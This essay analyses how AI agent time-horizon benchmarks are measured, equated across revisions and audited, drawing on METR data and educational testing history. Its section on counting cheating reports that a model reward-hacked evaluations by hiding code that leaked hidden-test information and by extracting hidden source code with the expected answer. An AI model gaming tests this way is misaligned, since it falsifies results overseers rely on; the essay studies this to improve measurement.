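When an AI model attempts the same task several times, its results are more alike than METR's formula implies. If length were the only thing about a task that affected success, about 60% of pairs of model and task would show all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that the real figure is 83%. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for a particular model.

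These differences undermine a popular interpretation of the curve. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human, which would give it a half-life like a radioactive atom. Later analyses, including Ord's own, concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support that conclusion.

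Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and it passes 90% of the easy one-hour tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. If the risk of failure per hour is constant within each type, the agent passes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, for an average of 41%. With a single constant risk for all tasks, the average would have fallen to 25%. The risk appears to drop in the second hour only because most of the successes come from easy tasks.

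Repeated runs provide more information. In this example, the chance of passing the same one-hour task twice is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%, which equals the chance of passing a two-hour task once. Zhao proves that these two chances are equal whenever the risk is constant within each task, the runs are independent and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the risk falls during a task, the chance of passing twice should be no higher than the chance of passing a task of double the length once.

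In METR's data, no AI model's results clearly supported a risk of failure that falls during a task. For five frontier models on the original suite, passing twice was more common than a constant or falling risk would predict. Zhao cautions that this could mean the risk rises during a task, or only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. On TH1.1, the result depended on whether the human times were measured or estimated, so errors in the times affect this analysis too.

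The variation between tasks also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It could mean the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of passing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it passes 80% of all tasks on average. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the choice of definition changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

### How to count cheating

The analyses so far use METR's decisions about which runs passed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, those decisions matter more than any choice of curve. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts reward hacking and any strategy the task forbids as cheating. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source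 code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three use the same runs and formula. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

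Counting the attempts as successes is the hardest choice to defend, because they are false passes and 270 hours is far longer than any task in the suite.

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The resulting interval for the time horizon has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative, since a model might cheat most on tasks it can't solve honestly.

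Counting the attempts as failures correctly records that the model didn't do what the task asked, but it can underestimate the model's ability, as Cursor's experiment with Opus 4.8 suggests. However, any cheating that METR missed still counts as success and raises the 11.3-hour figure.

A reanalysis can't resolve this because the honest attempts don't exist. METR would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. It suspects that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help. In the meantime, METR judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

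### Conclusions that hold across the analyses

The large difference between early and recent models remains under every choice of curve and every treatment of human times. METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, which uses the SIMEX adjustment and only private tasks, is 5 hours 9 minutes. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the same suite. Even if the flat region means GPT-4's horizon could be as long as 30 minutes, Opus 4.6's would still be ten times as long.

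The finding of rapid growth also holds up. In its January notes, METR lists the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, among the most important results and considers the horizon of any particular model less important. *Think Fast* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a different data set, which it uses to estimate time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The individual horizons are noisy, but the exponential trend persists when the analysis leaves out any one model or benchmark, or uses only questions with real human times. The growth rate is still imprecise. With longer tasks included, the estimated doubling time is 319 days, with an interval from 155 to 612.

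The recent growth rate is less certain than its stability in ErnestScribbler's analysis might suggest, because that analysis varied the human times but kept the tasks, passes and failures fixed. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell by about a fifth, a larger change than any in ErnestScribbler's results. Inconsistent treatment of cheating could also distort the trend if newer models cheat more. Even a 10% change matters for forecasts, since lengthening TH1.1's doubling time by that much would reduce a year's growth from 6.9-fold to 5.8-fold.

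The data don't support precise claims about the best models, such as that Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon rather than a 7-hour one, that its horizon is double GPT-5.2's, or that it can do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability. METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis, and a better formula can't make up for the shortage of long tasks with measured human completion times.

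## How to test whether a revised benchmark measures the same thing

METR needs more long tasks, but every task it adds changes the suite, and someone then has to check whether the new estimates are comparable with the old ones. Testing companies face this problem with each new edition of an exam. A student who sits a hard edition in May shouldn't get a lower mark than an equally able student who sat an easy one in March.

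### Five requirements for equating

Equating converts scores on one version of a test into scores on another so that people can use them interchangeably. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) develops a theory of when this is possible and lists five requirements, all of which have counterparts for AI models.

| Requirement | For two versions of an exam | For two versions of an agent benchmark |
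|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both measure the same ability | Both need the same skills, so one can't add open-ended research to software repair |
| Equal reliability | Both are equally precise | Both have similar noise from tasks and attempts |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back returns the original score | One formula places old models on the new scale and new models on the old scale |
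| Equity | Examinees have no reason to prefer either version | Developers have no reason to prefer either version for their model |
| Population invariance | The same conversion works for every group of examinees | The same conversion works for every developer's models |

Equity depends partly on reliability. Suppose a developer wants to advertise a score of at least 80%, but its model's true success rate is 70%. On a version with 40 independent tasks, the model would reach 80% by luck about one time in nine. On a version with 400 tasks of the same difficulty, this would happen less than one time in 10,000. The developer would therefore prefer the short version, even though the model's average score is the same on both. However, *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* treats equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement, and notes that the psychometrician Frederic Lord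 left it off his list.

Ordinary regression is unsuitable for converting scores between versions because it isn't symmetric, meaning that converting a score to the other version and back doesn't return the original score. If scores on two versions have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, regression predicts that a model 10 points above average on the old version will be 8 points above average on the new one. Using regression to convert those 8 points back gives 6.4 points instead of the original 10. A simple equating method avoids this by matching scores that are the same number of standard deviations from each version's average.

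To check population invariance, Dorans and Holland compare the conversion for each group with the conversion for everyone. For an old score *x*, the size of the disagreement is

√(Σ w(g) × (e(g, x) − e(x))²) / σ

where *w*(*g*) is group *g*'s share of the test-takers, *e*(*g*, *x*) is the converted score for that group, *e*(*x*) is the converted score for everyone, and *σ* is the standard deviation of scores on the new version. Suppose an old score of 50% corresponds to 53% for one developer's models, 59% for another's and 56% overall. If each developer supplies half the models and *σ* is 15 points, the disagreement is 3/15, or 0.2.

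Real tests never meet these conditions perfectly. For this reason, the Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls equity a tenet rather than a requirement. *Measuring Subpopulation Invariance in Test Equating with Equivalence Testing* focuses on whether a difference between groups is large enough to matter. In an equivalence test, evaluators choose the largest difference they will tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

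A corrected benchmark shouldn't be interchangeable with a faulty one. If the old grader failed many of a model's correct solutions, the model's developer has good reason to prefer the new version. The corrected version should still measure the same construct, while the other four requirements help readers decide whether old and new scores can appear on the same chart.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

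The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track what they know over time. Officials delayed publishing its 1986 reading results because they were so odd. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that, since the previous assessment, performance appeared to have fallen substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. This was apparently the first abnormal result in the programme's 18 years, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

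NAEP had changed several things at once. It had redefined its age groups, replaced three testing periods in the school year with a single one in spring, and adopted a design covering four subjects (Messick, 1985, *The 1986 NAEP Design*). A panel of experts concluded that changes in the test's design and administration had caused the fall in scores. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most panellists thought the changes might have harmed the performance of poorer students especially, which would violate population invariance. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real.

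The panel couldn't settle the disagreement from the 1986 results alone, because the pupils' ability and the test might both have changed. A bridge study can separate these changes by giving comparable groups of pupils the old and new forms of a test at the same time. NAEP ran one during its 1988 assessment, and *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analyses the results.

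Zwick and colleagues concluded that reading proficiency had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to its 1984 level in 1988. The much larger declines first reported probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, quotes the report's advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Zwick and colleagues still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP again left those results out of its trend report.

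A test can keep the same questions and still measure something different. This also applies to agent benchmarks, where an unchanged task can become easier or harder if evaluators change the scaffold or memory limit. METR did a kind of bridge study when it ran the same models and tasks on both Vivaria and Inspect.

Zwick and colleagues also recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. A benchmark maker could similarly run new tasks alongside the old ones for one release before counting them in the headline score.

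### The ImageNet replication

New tasks can differ from old ones even when their makers try to match them. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test for image-recognition models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

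The models ranked in nearly the same order on both test sets, and gains on the old set came with even larger gains on the new one. This suggests that overfitting didn't cause the drop in accuracy, even though researchers had spent years choosing models that did well on the original set. If the best models owed their lead to overfitting, they should have lost more accuracy than the others.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers selected the photographs. They had asked crowdworkers whether each candidate photograph showed a particular object and recorded the share who said it did. For the main test set, they matched these shares to those of the original photographs. When they instead used photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, accuracy dropped by only about 3 points on average. With the most frequently selected photographs of each object, it rose by about 2 points.

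Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a problem with the matching. Each selection frequency came from a small number of workers, so it was a noisy estimate of how recognisable the photograph was. Matching these estimates across two different pools doesn't match the true values.

Suppose every photograph has a true selection frequency of either 60% or 80%. The 80% photographs make up three quarters of the old collection but only one quarter of the new pool. Researchers show each photograph to ten workers and keep those that exactly seven select. Both kinds of photograph get seven votes about equally often, so the kept photographs have nearly the same mix as the pool they came from. Every kept photograph has an observed frequency of 70%, but the average true frequency is about 75% for the old ones and about 65% for the new ones.

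After allowing for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Selection noise therefore accounted for about 8 points, or 70% of the drop.

Agent benchmarks can have the same problem if their makers match new tasks to old ones by estimated human time. If the new tasks come from a pool of generally longer tasks, a new task labelled as four hours will probably take longer than an old task with the same label. Timing new people on a sample of tasks from both sets after selection would reveal the difference, because their times wouldn't have influenced which tasks the makers chose.

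### Running the same models on both versions

The best starting point is to run the same models on both versions with the same scaffold and limits. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) calls this a single-group design. Human examinees get tired or learn from the first test, so testers may have half of them take the two versions in reverse order. An AI model normally starts each run afresh, so the design is easier to use with models. The sample should include weak and strong models from several developers, since repairs can affect models differently.

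Developers withdraw old models, so evaluators often can't run all of them on the new version of a benchmark. They must compare the versions using anchor tasks, which are identical in both. Suppose the retired models averaged 50% on both the old version and its anchor tasks, while current models average 65% on the new version and 70% on the same anchors. The current models score 20 points higher on the anchors but only 15 points higher on the full benchmark, so the new version appears to be 5 points harder.

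This calculation assumes that progress on the anchor tasks is typical of progress on the rest. Leaked solutions can make this assumption false, because anchors have been in use longer than new tasks. If 5 of the 20 points gained on the anchors come from leaks, the two versions are equally hard and the apparent difference is due to contamination. Keeping the anchors private reduces this risk. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook lists outdated difficulty estimates among the problems that AI evaluation has barely begun to address.

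### Separating repairs from changes in the task set

Suppose an old suite has 100 tasks. Maintainers leave 70 alone, repair 20, drop 10 and add 20. A model passes 50 of the unchanged tasks in both versions. It passes 6 of the repaired tasks before the repair and 14 afterwards. It passes 4 of the dropped tasks and 8 of the new ones.

| Step | Tasks passed | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
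| Old suite | 60 of 100 | 60.0% | |
| Repair 20 tasks | 68 of 100 | 68.0% | +8.0 |
| Drop 10 tasks | 64 of 90 | 71.1% | +3.1 |
| Add 20 tasks | 72 of 110 | 65.5% | −5.7 |

The repair alone raises the score by 8.0 points, but the overall score rises by only 5.5 because the model passes just 40% of the new tasks. A reader who saw only the old and new totals would underestimate how much the faulty tasks had lowered the score.

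The split depends on the order of the steps, because dropping or adding tasks changes the weight of every task in the next step. If the maintainers drop the 10 tasks, add the 20 new ones and then make the repairs, the steps contribute +2.2, −4.0 and +7.3 points. Across all six possible orders, the repairs contribute between 6.7 and 8.9 points. The average over the six orders, known in game theory as the Shapley value, is 7.7 points for the repairs, 2.2 for dropping tasks and −4.4 for adding them.

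Maintainers should also publish how many individual results changed in each direction. The repaired tasks gained eight passes overall, which could mean that eight failures became passes, or that ten did while two passes became failures. If the repair changed the prompt, maintainers need to run new attempts at both the faulty and repaired versions, or they will mistake chance differences between attempts for an effect of the repair.

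In this example, the model passes 70% of the repaired tasks and 71% of the unchanged ones. That is mildly reassuring, because a much higher rate on the repaired tasks could mean that the repairs had made them too easy. But with only 20 repaired tasks, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 20 points. Someone still has to read the repairs to check whether they removed part of the work. For example, adding a required function name to a prompt makes the task fair, but adding the location of the bug also removes the work of finding it.

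The 70 unchanged tasks provide another check, because any change in the model's results on them would come from luck or from different test conditions. If the model had passed 53 of them in the new run instead of 50, its overall score would have been 2.7 points higher, at 68.2%.

### Tasks that favour one developer's models

A repaired task can be harder for one developer's models than for equally capable models from another. Educational testers call this differential item functioning. They can look for it by adding a term to the Rasch model, which predicts the chance of passing, *p*, from ability *θ* and difficulty *z*:

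log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − z − δg

In the added term, *g* is 1 for models from the developer in question and 0 for all others. If *δ* is zero, models of equal ability have the same chance of passing, whoever made them. A positive *δ* means the task is harder for that developer's models than for equally able models from other developers.

Suppose models from two developers do equally well on the unchanged tasks, but one developer's models pass 80% of the repaired tasks and the other's pass 50%. A model from the first developer might have helped write the repairs, or that developer's models might have seen some of the solutions. They could also be better at the subject those tasks cover. Comparing the same models on the faulty versions would help distinguish these explanations, because a subject advantage should usually have been visible before the repair, unless the faulty tests failed every model.

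Testing every task separately produces false alarms. With 110 fair tasks and the usual 5% threshold, about five or six will appear unfair by chance. It is safer to choose a few groups of tasks in advance, such as repaired tasks and new ones, and have an expert read any group that stands out. The item statistics that Truong and colleagues used to find suspect questions can help the expert choose what to read.

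### Why stable rankings aren't enough

Benchmark makers often reassure readers that a revision didn't change the ranking of models. Epoch AI reported this for FrontierMath, and seven models kept their order when METR moved to TH1.1. If two tests had nothing in common, seven models would finish in the same order only once in 5,040 times. A stable ranking is therefore good evidence that the two versions measure at least some of the same thing.

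Two benchmarks that rank models in the same order may have only something very general in common, because newer models tend to be better at most things. Five successive models might score 30%, 45%, 60%, 70% and 80% on a coding test and 20%, 50%, 55%, 75% and 90% on a maths test. The rankings are identical, but the maths test is not a corrected version of the coding test.

Evaluators can learn more by comparing models with similar overall ability but different strengths. If a model that is good at debugging and one that is good at writing new code tie on the old version but score far apart on the new one, the benchmark may now test a different mix of skills. The evaluators would then need to check whether the gap came from repaired tasks or new ones.

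Rankings also don't show how far apart models are. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra point represents the same improvement. A benchmark may put models in roughly the right order and still be a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up. For example, the move to TH1.1 made recent progress look faster without changing the order.

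A changed ranking doesn't prove that the benchmark now measures something different, either. Fixing flawed questions can alone reorder models, as happened when DeepSeek-R1 rose in the ranking on the corrected GSM8k.

### Linking versions through shared models

Linking is a looser way than equating to relate scores on different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use models that have taken several benchmarks to put all the benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses this method. It assumes that

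expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The formula can treat the old and new versions of a benchmark as two tests. Suppose *a* is 1 for both, and one model scores 60% on the old version and 40% on the new one. The new version is then 0.81 units harder. A second model that has taken only the new version and scored 60% should score about 77% on the old one.

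If someone runs the second model on the old version and it scores 65%, the prediction is wrong by 12 points. Some of the error may be noise, but a similar error for several models from the same developer would suggest that the two versions require different skills. The prediction assumes that one number is enough to describe each model's ability, so linking the two versions doesn't show that they measure the same thing. Only the prediction errors can provide evidence about that, and a model with very uneven skills is more useful for finding them than a typical one.

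Forecasters have also used the index to estimate time horizons for models that METR hasn't measured. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, describes a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Small errors in the rule matter when it is used to extrapolate far. A rise of 20 points multiplies the horizon by 16 if each doubling takes five points, but only by about 10 if it takes six.

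### Comparing benchmarks with real research tasks

An outside criterion is a result that a benchmark should predict but doesn't include. Software maintainers' decisions in METR's patch study are one example. Naam uses records of real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, and argues that benchmarks and forecasts based on them greatly overstate what agents can do on their own.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

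Naam estimates an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, or roughly six and nine hours.

There are good reasons to expect a gap. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. Training may widen the gap. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an argument that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has driven progress in coding and maths because software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder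 to use where success is less clear.

But the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam compares real tasks with time horizons extrapolated from an index, and the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is only 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Task lengths may not be comparable either. METR timed people who were new to each task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied here, the gaps would shrink from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4 times. Random errors in the estimated lengths of real tasks would also tend to lower the 80% horizon, as they do in METR's data.

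OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. OpenAI cautioned that changes in those choices might explain some of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The success rate could rise if researchers learn to delegate tasks that suit agents, or fall if they assign harder work as agents improve.

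Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. The choice of an 80% threshold may explain much of this. We can make a rough estimate by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve becomes shallower. Two points can't determine a curve reliably, especially for tasks much shorter than two hours, but the 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon grows slowly.

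METR's work at Anthropic offers some evidence against Naam's more sceptical reading. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. That would mean agents can be very useful to researchers even if they rarely finish long tasks alone. Naam responds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

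Outsiders can't easily judge the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to its opening notice, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, so its result isn't a fully independent check on them. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who relies on the agreement between METR's time horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench. These aren't three independent sources, since METR's suite includes the RE-Bench tasks.

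Naam's comparison is useful evidence about how far benchmark results carry over to ordinary research, but it can't show whether a revision such as TH1.1 was an improvement. To test that, researchers would need the same models' results on the old version, the new version and a set of real tasks, so they could see which version better predicts success on the real tasks.

Such a test needs many models. If ten models' scores correlate with real success at 0.6 on the old version and 0.8 on the new one, the 95% confidence intervals are about −0.05 to 0.89 and 0.34 to 0.95. The improvement could easily be due to chance. Even a real improvement might come from new tasks that more closely resemble the real work, which would make the benchmark more useful but also change what it measures.

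### Safeguards against one-sided corrections

Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to detect. Maintainers should write down what the suite is supposed to cover before they correct individual tasks. Moses describes educational tests as starting from such a specification, and METR says that preparing TH1.1 showed how important it is to define the set of tasks it wants to measure.

Random sampling lets auditors estimate how common flaws are without relying on the tasks that a particular model failed. If they review 100 randomly chosen tasks from a large suite and find 16 flawed, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 10% to 24%. They can also review suspicious tasks at a higher rate than the rest. Suppose a suite has 500 tasks, of which 100 look suspicious. Auditors review all 100 and find 50 flawed, then review a random 80 of the other 400 and find 4 flawed. Scaling those 4 up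 to 400 tasks gives 20, so the estimate for the whole suite is 70 flawed tasks, or 14%. Reviewing only the suspicious tasks would have shown that at least 10% of the suite was flawed.

Reviewers should first judge each task without knowing which models passed it, because learning that a leading model failed may make them more willing to blame the task. They eventually need to see some attempts, since a clever solution can reveal a fault in the tests that nobody would otherwise notice. Maintainers can remove the models' names and the grader's verdicts from those attempts, and record the reviewers' opinions before and after they read the attempts. This reduces the risk of favouritism but doesn't remove it, because reviewers may still recognise a model's style.

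Auditors should check passes as carefully as failures. Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks, and random samples show that 5% of its passes and 10% of its failures are wrong. Correcting both kinds of error removes 15 passes and adds 20, so the score rises from 60% to 61%. Correcting only the failures would raise the score to 64%. The samples don't have to be the same size, but reviewers should spend as much time on each pass as on each failure and require equally strong evidence to overturn either.

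Maintainers should also set the repair rules before anyone calculates new scores. The rules should define a flaw, state which changes count as repairs and say when a task must be dropped. They should also say when the audit ends. Otherwise, maintainers can keep looking for flaws while a favoured model's score seems too low and stop once it looks right, even if every repair is justified.

Some flaws show up only after rescoring. In WebArena, for example, maintainers might not think to check whether the judge model accepts empty answers until a weak agent scores surprisingly high. They shouldn't leave such a flaw unfixed just because their rules didn't mention it. They can repair it, record that they found it after seeing the results, and publish the scores with and without the repair.
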